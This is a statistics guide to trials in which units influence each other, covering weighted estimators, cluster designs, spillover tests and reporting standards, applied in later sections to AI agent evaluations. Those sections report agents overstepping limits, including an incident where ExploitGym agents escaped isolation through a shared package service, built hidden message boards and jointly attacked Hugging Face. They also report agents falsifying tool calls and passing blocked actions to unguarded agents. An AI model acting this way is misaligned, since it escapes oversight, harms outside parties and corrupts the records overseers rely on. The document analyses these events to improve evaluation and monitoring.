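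The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides the weighted total of outcomes by the number of people in the trial, and Hájek's divides it by the sum of the weights. Suppose that 400 people each have three contacts, so that about 25 should end up fully unexposed. By chance 30 do, and 6 of them act on a harmful output. Horvitz–Thompson gives $6 \times 16/400 = 24\%$, while Hájek gives $6/30 = 20\%$. If all 30 had done so, Horvitz–Thompson would have given 120%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is right on average over all possible assignments. Hájek's is usually more stable but has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

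When a network is too complex to calculate exposure probabilities exactly, researchers can estimate them by running their assignment program thousands of times and counting how often each person receives each level of exposure. By Aronow and Samii's formula, if the rarest exposure has a probability of 1 in 2,000, at least 10,593 runs keep the relative bias from this approximation below 0.5%.

Aronow and Samii also compared weighted and unweighted estimates by simulating a treatment on real friendship networks from 144 American school classes. The outcome was the number of after-school activities a student did, and having a treated friend raised it by about 0.54. The simple difference in averages overstated this effect by 0.42, because students with more friends also did more activities. Its 95% confidence intervals missed the true effect in all 500 simulated trials. Both weighted estimators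 had no visible bias, and their intervals contained the true effect at least 96% of the time.

In the anti-conflict experiment, 28 of 56 schools hosted the programme, and half of the eligible students in those schools took part. The outcome was whether students said they wore the programme's wristband. The table gives Hájek estimates of the effects, in percentage points, relative to schools that had no programme.

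| Exposure | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At a host school, with no other exposure | +5.8 | 6.4 |
| Not taking part, but with a peer who did | +15.4 | 3.7 |
| Taking part, with no peer who did | +29.2 | 12.3 |
| Taking part, with a peer who did | +30.7 | 4.9 |

The second row gives strong evidence of spillover. The standard error in the third row is large because few participants lacked a participating peer, so the trial can't show whether having one makes any difference to participants.

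### Clusters and impossible exposures

Suppose that 400 staff work in 100 groups of four, and that everyone in a group influences the other three. To estimate the global effect, the company compares people whose whole group has the tool with people whose whole group doesn't. In world A, with an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the design makes a large difference:

| | One coin toss per person | One coin toss per group |
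|---|---|---|
| Chance of each of the two exposures | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Weight | 16 | 2 |
| People expected at the two levels together | 50 | 400 |
| Effective sample size | 43 | 348 |
| Standard error of the global effect | 10 points | 3.5 points |

If researchers toss a coin for each person, about 350 people have both treated and untreated groupmates and contribute nothing to the comparison. Researchers could use their data by assuming that the rate falls linearly as saturation rises, but the estimate would then depend on that assumption.

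The weight of 2 also depends on the cluster boundaries. If a person's three contacts belong to three other clusters, four separate coin tosses decide the exposure and the weight is 16 again. Karwa and colleagues prove that the worst-case variance of cluster designs can grow exponentially with the number of contacts. For the global effect, they propose selecting people so far apart in the network that no two share a contact. One coin toss can then assign treatment to a selected person and all of their contacts, and the variance grows much more slowly.

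Some exposures have zero probability. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, nobody can lack the tool while a groupmate has it, so the weight for spillover can't be calculated. A person who works alone can't have a treated contact under any design. Researchers have to leave such people out of the comparison and say whom the result still describes. Aronow and Samii restricted their comparison to 2,050 students who could have received every level of exposure.

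### Standard errors that follow the design

If researchers randomised teams, the standard error has to reflect variation between teams. A cluster-robust standard error does this by adding up the residuals in each cluster before squaring them. For an arm with $n$ people, where $e_{ij}$ is the outcome of person $i$ in cluster $j$ minus the arm's average, the variance of that average is

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_j\Big(\sum_{i \in j} e_{ij}\Big)^2.$$

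If all ten people in a team score 10 points above the average, squaring their residuals separately gives $10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$, but adding them first gives $100^2 = 10{,}000$. If five people were 10 points above and five were 10 points below, the residuals would sum to zero and the team would contribute zero. The formula therefore accounts for the correlation in the data without requiring anyone to assume a value for it.

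With few clusters, this variance estimate is too small on average, because each cluster pulls the arm's average towards itself and so shrinks its own residuals. For $k$ equal clusters per arm, researchers can multiply the variance by $k/(k-1)$ and take the interval from a t distribution with $2k-2$ degrees of freedom. This widens the interval by 44% with four clusters per arm, but by only 6% with 20. Statistical packages apply different corrections by default, so readers cannot tell from "we used cluster-robust standard errors" which correction the researchers applied.

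Cluster-robust errors also assume that clusters do not influence each other. When they do, or when a trial randomises individuals who influence each other, the usual standard error may be too small. Sävje and colleagues propose multiplying the usual variance by a measure of how much people's outcomes depend on the same treatments. The measure is based on a count, for each person, of everyone whose outcome depends on at least one treatment that also affects that person, who is included in the count. In groups of four, the count is 4, so the variance is multiplied by 4 and the standard error doubles.

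The average count may be too small a multiplier if the counts differ between people, because the most connected people may also have the most variable outcomes. The largest count is safe in large samples but often larger than necessary. Sävje and colleagues also propose an intermediate multiplier, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which pairs are entangled.

Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 4,000 staff, who work in groups of four, and find a direct effect of −6 percentage points.

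| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.06 | −8.1 to −3.9 |
| Variance multiplied by 4 | 2.12 | −10.2 to −1.8 |
| Variance multiplied by 4, with Chebyshev's inequality | 2.12 | −15.5 to +3.5 |

A 95% confidence interval based on Chebyshev's inequality extends 4.47 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96, because the inequality holds for any distribution. This wider interval is unnecessary when interference is confined to groups of four. It becomes relevant when a few people influence very many others, since the estimate may then be far from normally distributed even in a large trial.

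The multipliers guard against the worst case, but interference sometimes makes an estimate more precise. When nobody knows the network, researchers can still calculate how large the multiplier would have to be to change the conclusion. The interval in the second row would include zero at a multiplier of about 8.4, so the result would hold for groups of eight but not groups of nine.

Randomisation inference uses a test like the one for the London and Leeds offices instead of a formula for the standard error. When there are too many possible assignments to list, researchers assume that the tool changed nobody's outcome and redraw the assignment many times by the trial's own rules. If the trial assigned teams, each redraw has to reassign whole teams. A small p-value is evidence that the tool affected somebody, but it does not separate the effect of a person's own tool from the effect of a colleague's.

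### Testing for spillover

A test for spillover has to allow the tool to affect its own user. That breaks ordinary randomisation inference, because nobody knows what a user's outcome would have been without the tool. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, get round this by redrawing only part of the assignment:

1. State the null hypothesis that a person's outcome may depend on their own treatment but not on anyone else's.
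2. Choose some "focal" people without looking at their outcomes.
3. Choose a statistic that uses only focal people's outcomes, such as the average among those with a treated contact minus the average among those without one.
4. Keep the focal people's own treatments fixed and redraw everyone else's by the trial's rules.
5. Recalculate the statistic with the observed outcomes, which the null hypothesis says would have been the same.
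6. Repeat this thousands of times, and take as the p-value the share of redraws with a statistic at least as far from zero as the real one.

The p-value is valid for any network and sample size. The choice of focal people affects only the test's power, which is its chance of detecting spillover that exists.

A variant tests whether influence travels beyond direct contacts. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* explains that researchers also hold fixed the treatments of the focal people's contacts, called "buffer" units, and redraw only the remaining treatments. Athey and colleagues also test whether a narrow definition of a contact misses some influence. For instance, researchers who count as contacts only people who exchanged at least five messages could test whether those who exchanged one to four also matter.

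A non-significant result is weak evidence that there was no spillover. Suppose 400 staff work in pairs, with one focal person in each pair, and a partner's tool lowers the focal person's rate of harmful actions from 17% to 13%. If about 100 focal people have a treated partner and 100 do not, the estimated difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The test would detect this spillover only about 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 5,000 staff.

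Even with more data, the test can't detect influence between focal people, whose treatments never change, or influence through contacts missing from the researchers' records. It would also miss effects that cancel out. If a partner's tool helps half of the focal people and harms the other half equally, the difference in averages stays near zero. The test would also miss the effect of warnings sent to a channel that everyone reads, because focal people with and without treated contacts are equally exposed. A report should therefore give the estimated spillover with its interval. An interval from −11 to +9 points shows how imprecise the estimate is, which "p = 0.84" does not.

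### When nobody knows who influences whom

Sävje and colleagues show that ordinary estimators can approach the average effect of changing one person's treatment while the others receive theirs as in the trial. Their result requires no map of the network, but it does require interference to be limited enough that the average entanglement count, which is 4 in the groups of four, becomes a negligible share of the sample as the trial grows. If one administrator's tool sends warnings to the entire company, everyone's outcome depends on that one coin toss. Everyone is then entangled with everyone else, and adding staff does not make the estimate converge.

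Each person's assignment must also be unrelated to the assignments of the people who affect them. Researchers often match similar people in pairs and treat one person in each pair, which can improve precision. But suppose they pair people who share a desk, and each person's rate is 20%, minus 6 points if they have the tool and minus 8 points if their partner has it. Every treated person then has an untreated partner and a rate of 14%, while every control has a treated partner and a rate of 12%. The tool appears to raise the rate by 2 points, although a person's own tool lowers it by 6 and treating everyone would lower it by 14. A larger trial would only estimate the same +2 more precisely. Assigning each person by a separate coin toss would give the correct direct effect of −6. Pairing people who have no contact with each other would also give it in a large trial.

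Sävje later extended this approach to exposure mappings. However wrong the mapping is, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased for the expected exposure effect, which averages over everything the mapping leaves out. For the estimate to also become precise in a large trial, specification errors (the gaps between people's actual outcomes and their average outcomes at that exposure level) must be nearly independent across people, but they can be large.

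Errors cause problems when everyone shares them. Sävje's example is a vaccine trial large enough to produce herd immunity under some assignments but not others. In a trial of the warning tool, the security team might shut down the AI system for everybody once enough staff report problems. Outcomes across the company would then change together, regardless of each person's exposure. Authors generally can't establish from the data that the errors are independent enough, so they have to argue for it. They should also change the wording of the result from "the effect of having a treated contact" to "the average effect of having a treated contact under this trial's assignments".

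### An average that matches no policy

A precise estimate of such an average can still mislead a company, as Auerbach and colleagues warned with their policing example. Their model shows how the sign can flip. Suppose each tool prevents one harmful action a year by its own user. Half of the staff receive warnings from five colleagues, whose tools each prevent one more action. The other half receive passed-on work from five colleagues, whose tools each cause two. The researchers' contact list includes everyone who sends warnings but only one in five of those who pass on work.

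| Effect of one more tool, in harmful actions a year | True | With the incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| On its user | −1 | −1 |
| On other people | $(-5+10)/2 = +2.5$ | $(-5+2)/2 = -1.5$ |
| Total | +1.5 | −2.5 |

A finer exposure mapping doesn't always improve estimates. Each extra exposure level leaves fewer people at every level, and the review *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) notes that both weighted estimators need enough observations at a level to be reliable. Loomba and Eckles show that adding detail to a mapping that is already correct can also make it impossible to determine a policy's average outcome from the exposure averages.

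*Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (2026) takes a more constructive approach. It starts from the effect of slightly changing everyone's chance of treatment, which can be defined without an exposure mapping, and shows how the quantities targeted by direct and spillover estimates under a wrong mapping relate to that effect. Researchers who doubt their mapping can then state which policy question their two estimates relate to, but they still can't claim that the estimates answer it. The paper doesn't claim this for an arbitrary mapping either.

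### Bounds on spillover that nobody measured

Many trials have only one saturation and no contact records, but researchers can still report how large unmeasured spillover would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the trial of 4,000 staff informs a decision about giving everyone the tool, and outcomes follow the straight-line model used for worlds A and B. If $c$ is the effect on a person of treating all of their colleagues, the global effect is $-6 + c$.

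| Assumed spillover $c$ | Global effect | 95% interval, variance multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −8 (world A) | −14 | −18.2 to −9.8 |
| 0 | −6 | −10.2 to −1.8 |
| +1.8 | −4.2 | −8.4 to 0 |
| +6 (world B) | 0 | −4.2 to +4.2 |

The trial supports full deployment only if harmful spillover is below about 1.8 points. Readers who know how often staff pass flagged work to each other can judge whether spillover that small is plausible. If colleagues' tools never do harm, full deployment lowers the rate by at least the estimated 6 points, apart from chance error, even if the relationship is not a straight line. That conclusion is false in world B, where colleagues' tools sometimes do harm.

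*A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Causal Inference Under Interference* (2025) lets researchers gauge how strong ignored interference would have to be to change a finding. It also covers unmeasured confounding (hidden differences between the groups) and finds that confounding distorts results differently when units interfere. Confounding matters most in evaluations without random assignment, such as those comparing teams that chose the tool with teams that did not.

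*Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) derives bounds by assuming limits on how much other people's treatments can change an outcome and how strongly people's assignments depend on each other. If either limit is zero, this source of bias disappears. A simple version of the idea can be applied to the earlier team of ten with exactly five tools, where a treated person has four treated colleagues out of nine and a control has five. If treating all colleagues can change a person's rate by at most 10 points in either direction, the bias in the direct effect is at most $10/9 \approx 1.1$ points. An estimate of −5.1 then becomes a range of −6.2 to −4.0, before any allowance for chance. The paper proves that its own bounds are sharp, so researchers need further assumptions to get a narrower range.

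Bounds can also be computed when the exposure mapping is wrong, but according to *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026), they can be wide when few people have highly treated neighbourhoods or when the assignment is strongly clustered. Counting friends of friends as contacts can make the mapping more realistic but widen the bounds further. A wide range reflects the uncertainty in these cases, and authors should report it even if it includes zero.

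### What to print beside each estimate

An estimate of an exposure effect needs more than a confidence interval beside it:

- **Exposure probabilities:** the smallest, median and largest chance of each exposure level, the largest weight, and the number of people left out because their chance was zero. Authors should say whether they calculated or simulated the chances.
- **Effective sample size:** for unequal weights $w_i$, this is roughly $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If 20 people have a weight of 2 and five have a weight of 16, the 25 people are worth about 11. Clustering reduces the number further, through the design effect.
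- **Intracluster correlation:** the observed value for that outcome, with its own interval, since a few clusters can't estimate it precisely.
- **Variance method:** the level of clustering, the number of clusters, the small-sample correction, and any multiplier for interference. For randomisation inference, authors should give the null hypothesis, the rule for redrawing the assignment and the number of redraws.
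- **Sensitivity range:** the estimates under the weakest and strongest spillover that the authors consider plausible, their reasons for those limits, and the amount of spillover at which the conclusion would change.

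## Evaluations in which AI agents or users share a system

Evaluators of AI agents usually count each run as an independent observation, which is correct only if no run can change another's outcome. Agents that share files or a quota can affect each other, and so can users of the same AI service.

### How runs lose their independence

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting every run from a clean environment. Otherwise, leftover files, cached data or exhausted resources can make many runs fail together. Leftover files can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier runs.

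A shared system can cause correlation, interference or both. For example, a server with too little memory may crash fifty runs in one afternoon regardless of their experimental condition, which makes their outcomes correlated. Interference occurs if agents with a safeguard use more memory and this crashes the agents without it.

| Shared part | How a treated run can affect a control run | Possible check |
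|---|---|---|
| Files and code history | Leaves notes, scripts or solutions behind | Compare the starting environment with a clean copy |
| Long-term memory | Stores a lesson that the control run retrieves | Log which run wrote each entry and which runs read it |
| Cache | Stores an altered file that the control run receives | Give each run its own cache |
| Rate limit or computing power | Uses up the quota | Log refused and delayed requests in each arm |
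| Tools that change data | Deletes a record that the control run needs | Give each run its own copy of the database |
| Grader | Changes the control run's score, if the grader ranks runs against each other | Grade each run separately |

Rate limits are easy to overlook because they can affect both arms equally. Suppose 100 agents share a limit of 1,000 tool calls a minute, and each makes 9 calls a minute. A new safeguard checks each call by making a second one. Giving it to half of the agents raises demand from 900 calls to 1,350, so if the service rejects the excess at random, 26% of calls fail in both arms. The arms have the same failure rate, even though no calls would fail without the safeguard and 44% would fail if every agent had it.

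Units can also share the model itself. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. Training on one record may change how the model responds to others, so *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) drops the no-interference assumption and lets each outcome depend on the whole assignment.

### Coin tosses within a run

One run can contain many treatments that affect each other. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), the researchers randomise at several points in each run. When an agent proposes a tool call, for example, a coin toss decides whether a review takes place first or the call goes straight ahead. If $A_t$ is 1 when the intervention happens at point $t$, and $H_t$ is everything observed in the run so far, the design sets

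$$\Pr(A_t = 1 \mid H_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Earlier reviews may change what the agent does later, including how many calls it proposes. Each new coin toss is still random given that history, so the comparison at each point is fair. Researchers can use the same runs to study different kinds of action and to evaluate rules for when to intervene.

A simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed calls estimates the effect of reviewing one more call in runs where about half of the earlier calls were reviewed. Like a direct effect at 50% saturation, this estimate is a poor guide to the effect of full deployment, in which every call is reviewed. The report should give the number of runs beside the number of calls, because 10,000 calls from 50 runs provide only 50 independent histories, or fewer if the runs share a system.

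### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that each run had its own container, a workspace meant to be isolated, but that the containers shared a service for installing software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used this service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and expects that it missed some of their errors.

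Any rate calculated from these counts depends on the denominator. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but did not publish the exact number, so the denominators in the first two rows below are assumptions.

| Denominator | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were 50,000 | 1.4% |
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |
| About 1,200 agents on the message board | 58% |
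| 533 agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% |

None of these figures measures the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company. METR found that participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that a method of attack worked. If that agent had failed, hundreds of others might have done something else.

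The design effect shows how much even mild correlation costs. If all 1,200 runs belong to one group with an intracluster correlation of 0.01, their effective sample size is

$$\frac{1{,}200}{1 + 1{,}199 \times 0.01} \approx 92.$$

For the 58% of agents on the board who joined, this changes the 95% interval from 56–61% to 48–68%.

Even the wider interval overstates the precision. The correlation of 0.01 is invented, and it can't be estimated from this incident because that requires several groups. The formula also describes runs whose outcomes resemble each other, but here one run's discovery changed what the others did. For estimating how often a shared environment produces a coordinated attack, the whole incident is one cluster, so the data are one attack in one environment. An exact 95% interval for one out of one is 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval is unreliable, since METR investigated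 this environment because an attack had happened there.

Other evidence suggests that the message board was not an isolated event. OpenAI found that agents had built one during training in May. OpenAI wiped the service on 6 July, and by 8 July agents had started two new boards, about five hours apart. METR says the agent that started the second was unaware of the first.

But these episodes are not independent either. While the earlier board existed, OpenAI trained the model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI believes this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. Wiping a server removes the messages but leaves whatever the model learned from using them. Starting each run in a clean environment therefore doesn't prevent carryover from one period to the next.

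### Who was exposed, and what it did to their scores

The agents that found the board were not a random sample. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Per task, they came up about 47 times as often as the others. OpenAI also found that an agent's chance of taking part could rise with the amount of reasoning it was allowed.

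Comparing agents on the board with agents off it would therefore mix the effect of contact with the effect of having an impossible task. METR's data can't be used for this comparison anyway, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name. Evaluators who plan such a comparison should keep the transcripts of unexposed runs and compare runs on the same task with the same budget.

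Contact between agents could raise or lower an agent's score. Some agents worked together on genuine solutions to their tasks. Others volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results would help the rest of the group. In both cases, a per-run success rate would partly measure what the group did, although readers would take it as the ability of one agent.

### More environments instead of more runs

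Evaluators could split the same 1,200 runs among 20 separate environments with 60 runs each. With a correlation of 0.01, this raises the effective sample size from 92 to about 755. If one discovery can change the behaviour of a whole group, the correlation may be far higher. At 0.2, the effective sample size is about 5 with one environment and 94 with 20.

Researchers can also use several environments to test a safeguard. If ten environments apply it to every agent and ten apply it to none, the difference in outcomes between the two sets estimates the global effect for groups of 60. One environment per arm would not be enough, as with the London and Leeds offices.

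An evaluation that puts the safeguard on only half of the agents in each environment measures a different effect. Suppose that 10% of agents attempt a forbidden action when none has the safeguard. The safeguard blocks every attempt by its own agent, but half of the blocked agents each persuade an unguarded agent to make the attempt for them. If each environment has 30 guarded and 30 unguarded agents, the safeguard blocks three attempts on average, and unguarded agents make 1.5 additional ones. The rate of unblocked attempts is then 0% among guarded agents and 15% among unguarded agents.

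| Comparison | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Guarded against unguarded agents, at 50% | −15 |
| All agents, 50% guarded against none | −2.5 |
| All agents, all guarded against none | −10 |

Delegation of this kind is realistic. On the message board, agents gave each other assignments, and a few coordinators directed large projects.

Group size is also part of the estimand. METR judged that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Results from groups of 60 may therefore not generalize well to groups of 1,200, and results from isolated runs may generalize even less well. A company that deploys agents one at a time can use the isolated runs, but one that deploys them in large groups needs at least some environments of that size, even though each counts as only one cluster.

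### Safeguards on live services

Developers can turn on a new safeguard for 1% of accounts, then 10%, and so on. This staged rollout limits the damage if the safeguard fails, but the early stages provide almost no evidence about displacement.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a week, spread evenly over its accounts, and all of them succeed without a safeguard. The safeguard blocks every harmful request on protected accounts, but attackers retry 60% of the blocked requests on an unprotected account.

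| Accounts protected | Harm per unprotected account (before rollout = 100) | Successful requests on the service |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.6 | 996 |
| 10% | 106.7 | 960 |
| 50% | 160 | 800 |
| 90% | 640 | 640 |
| 100% | – | 0 |

At every stage before the last, a comparison of the arms shows 100% less harm on protected accounts, but total harm has fallen by only 0.4% at the first stage and 20% at the halfway point. Displacement raises harm on unprotected accounts, but at 1% coverage this rise is far too small to detect. At later stages, the developer also has to rule out a general increase in attacks as the cause. It could do this by randomizing the timing of each increase in coverage, or by tracking whether users blocked on one account soon appear on another.

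The zero in the last row covers only one service. Attackers with no unprotected account left may take those 600 requests to another provider or to a model on their own computer, where the developer can't count them. A report should therefore describe the outcome as harm on the service and state whether anyone looked for displacement elsewhere.

Randomising by account works poorly when one person can open several. Developers can link accounts through payment details or devices and assign each linked group to one condition. They will miss some links, so the report should estimate how much harm comes from people with accounts in both arms. These people's share of users can be misleading, because they might be only 1% of users but send 40% of the harmful requests. Displacement of requests between their accounts could then account for much of the result.

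Attackers also adapt faster when more of them face the safeguard. Suppose each attacker has a 1% chance per week of finding a way round it, and publishes the method. With ten attackers in the first stage, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given week is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. With 1,000 attackers after full rollout, it is practically certain. A safeguard may therefore work throughout a small trial and fail within days of full deployment. Reporting the effect week by week, at each level of coverage, shows a decline that an average would hide.

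### Evidence from recorded runs

It is unclear whether any AI developer has published a randomised or staged trial of a safeguard on a live service. The closest evidence in OpenAI's report comes from an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Preliminary experiments found that the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products can reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100.

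OpenAI doesn't report how many runs this result is based on. If 5% of runs compromised infrastructure without those measures, a hundredfold reduction would bring the rate to 0.05%. Zero compromises in 300 runs would only rule out rates above about 1%, which would establish only a fivefold reduction. Ruling out rates above 0.05% would take about 6,000 runs without a compromise, and more if the runs shared a system. OpenAI also doesn't say whether agents in this evaluation could contact each other, as they could in July.

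A second test applied a safeguard called auto-review, in which another model checks risky tool calls, to recorded runs from the incident. OpenAI reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Because the test measures detection in a fixed record, it can't show how blocking an action would have changed what agents did next. In a live system, blocking the first agent might have stopped hundreds of others from joining, or the blocked agent might have asked another to try. Without the number of harmless actions flagged, readers also can't judge how much the safeguard would interfere with harmless work.

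OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, during an earlier ExploitGym evaluation, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

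### An experiment on a simulated platform

In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) study a platform whose operator doesn't know which users are human or who influences whom. They test their method on a simulated dating forum with 200 users, all played by the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was instructed to play half of them as optimistic "humans" who feel inspired by success stories, and the other half as cynical bots posing as humans.

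In each round, a user saw four discussion threads and could reply to, like or skip each one. The outcome was how many of the four the user replied to or liked. Threads with more replies were more likely to appear in other users' feeds, so one user's reply affected what others saw. The treatment replaced one thread with a post about a couple who had met on the platform. The treatment was meant to counter the bots' negative posts, so it resembles a measure against manipulation more than a filter or a monitor.

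After four rounds without treatment, the researchers copied the platform into three parallel versions and ran each for another 12 rounds. Everyone received the treatment in one version and no one did in another. In the third, each user's chance of treatment rose from 20% to 50% and then 80%. Comparing the first two versions gives the true global effect, which researchers could not observe on a real platform. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with new users.

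| Users | True effect on threads engaged with per round |
|---|---|
| Humans | +0.505 |
| Bots | −0.418 |
| Everybody | +0.043 |

The treatment had a large effect on each type of user, but its average effect across users was almost zero. Standard estimates from the third version were all near zero, even when the comparison was restricted to users who were probably human, so the mixture of humans and bots can't fully explain them. Interference presumably explains much of the rest.

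The researchers' own method assumes that the operator has a probability of being human for each user, for instance from a classifier. It sorts users into about nine groups that differ in their expected share of humans and in how much treatment they received. For group $g$ in round $t$, it fits the average outcome as

$$\bar{Y}_{g,t} = \delta_H q_g + \delta_A(1-q_g) + \left[\tau_H q_g + \tau_A(1-q_g)\right]\pi_{g,t} + \alpha\pi_t + \beta\bar{Y}_{t-1} + \gamma\pi_t\bar{Y}_{t-1}.$$

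Here $q_g$ is the group's expected share of humans and $\pi_{g,t}$ is the share of the group that received treatment. The $\delta$ terms are the baselines for humans ($H$) and AI bots ($A$), and the $\tau$ terms are the direct effects. The last three terms describe the influence of the whole platform, through its treated share $\pi_t$ and its average outcome in the previous round. The researchers fit the equation, use it to predict human outcomes with everybody treated and with nobody treated, and take the difference.

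With a classifier that misjudged about 2% of users, the method's average error over the 12 rounds was 0.037, which is small compared with the effect of 0.505. In the last round, the method's error with a more accurate classifier was larger, at −0.159, or almost a third of the effect. Overman and colleagues attribute this to the groups varying less in composition when the classifier is more certain.

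The experiment is good evidence that an average can hide opposite effects on humans and bots, but weaker evidence that the method would work on a real platform. The instructions to the model largely determined the sign of each effect, and the operator's estimate of the overall share of humans was always correct. The equation also gives humans and bots the same response to the rest of the platform, an assumption that may be false elsewhere. The sample is ten simulated platforms, not 2,000 independent users.

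A company that tests a safeguard on a service used by both people and agents should report the effect on each group separately, along with the error rate of the method it uses to tell them apart.

### Isolation checks and contact logs

An isolation check plants something in one run and looks for it in another. LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)*, a commercial test, tells an agent a secret in one session and checks whether the agent knows it in the next. It does the same with a file. Passing shows that neither the secret nor the file carried over between the sessions tested. The test would not detect an outside service that separate containers share, as in July, or contact between simultaneous runs.

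Even if a hundred checks find no leak, the leak rate could still be about 3%. An evaluation with 1,200 simultaneous runs has 719,400 pairs of runs, so even one contact per 100,000 pairs would mean about seven contacts. Evaluators should therefore test the shared services themselves while several runs are active, and repeat the checks during the evaluation.

A contact log records which run wrote something, which run read it and when. METR had to reconstruct when individual actions happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Timing mattered because agents that reached the board during the attack joined in very quickly. An evaluator who completes all control runs before starting the treated ones would confuse this kind of exposure with the effect of the treatment.

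Any log may be incomplete. METR tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to the runs they came from, and estimated from this that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. Any evaluator can use this check, though it can't reveal undiscovered channels. Agents had also falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found them doing this only in small tests, but evaluators should still measure outcomes from a record that the agents can't alter.

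A report on agents or accounts that share a system should disclose:

- every service, file store, quota and grader that units shared, with a diagram if there are many
- the isolation checks, their timing, the number performed and the number failed
- the number of units with known contact, the number of contacts between arms, and the estimated completeness of the log
- the number of separate environments in each arm, with the analysis repeated on the assumption that each is one cluster
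- the order of the runs, their start and end times, the rule that set the order, and every reset or simultaneous shutdown
- any training of the model in an environment where earlier runs had left material or made contact
- for live services, the coverage at each stage, the method of linking accounts, and any measurement of harm elsewhere

Sharing the transcripts lets others check these statements. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark with public logs. After somebody discovered that agents could exploit the git history, outsiders used the logs to assess how much this had affected the published results.

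## A complete example report

The trial in this section and all its numbers are invented. A company tests the warning tool in 60 teams of ten people. It gives the tool to nobody in 20 teams, to a random half of each team in another 20, and to everybody in the last 20. The indented passages and the tables of counts and effects are the trial's report, and the rest is commentary.

### Title, estimand and registration

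> Effect of a warning tool on harmful actions by staff who use AI: a two-stage cluster randomised trial in 60 teams

Campbell and colleagues want a cluster trial's title to identify the design, partly so that an apparently large sample does not mislead readers. They cite a review of trials published between 2000 and 2007 in which only 48% were clearly identifiable as cluster randomised from the title or abstract.

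> This trial estimates the global effect of the warning tool, which is the percentage of all staff who would act on a harmful AI output within twelve weeks if everyone had the tool, minus the percentage who would if nobody had it. We assume that giving someone the tool affects only people on their team.

A published trial with this kind of design shows why the sentence belongs in the abstract. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* (Oles, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) reports on home visits by health workers in 99 villages in Honduras. The researchers assigned each village a saturation, from 0% to 100% of households, then picked the households at random. In an exemplary methods section, they state that people may influence each other within villages but not between them, cite earlier evidence from another part of Honduras, and explain that the main result is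 the total effect, which includes spillover from other visited households.

The abstract, however, reports only that parents "targeted for the intervention" were 16.4% more likely to have their newborn checked within three days. A reader of the abstract alone won't know that the comparison is with villages that had no visits, or that the figure is an average over seven saturations between 5% and 100%.

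> We registered the trial and its analysis plan three weeks before assigning the teams, when we had no outcome data. All 600 people had already enrolled. We randomised teams because we expected users to tell their teammates about warnings or pass flagged work to them. A person's team is the one listed in the staff directory on the day of assignment. The only primary outcome is whether a person's activity log shows them acting on at least one harmful output in twelve weeks. The global effect is the primary estimand, and the other four effects are secondary. Assuming an intracluster correlation of 0.05, we had about 83% power to detect a fall from 20% to 8%. Anyone not assigned the tool who opens it even once counts as contaminated. The AI system ran on the same model version throughout. Our plan had no rule for missing logs, so all analyses of missing outcomes are post hoc.

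### Flow of teams and people

> We assessed 67 teams. Four managers declined, and three teams already had a similar tool.

| | 0% teams | 50% teams, with tool | 50% teams, without tool | 100% teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams randomised | 20 | 20 | The same 20 | 20 |
| People randomised | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Opened the tool | 0 | 97 | 2 | 191 |
| No recorded outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10, in 8 teams |
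| Teams analysed | 20 | 20 | The same 20 | 20 |
| People analysed | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Acted on a harmful output | 40 (20%) | 10 (10%) | 16 (16%) | 12 (6%) |

The 12 people who were given the tool but never opened it, and the two who borrowed a login, stay in their assigned columns. The 50% teams need two columns because a single figure of 26 events among 200 people would not show the difference between people given the tool and their colleagues.

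Ten people in the 100% teams have no recorded outcome, yet the analysis includes all 200. The effect of including these ten is reported after the main results.

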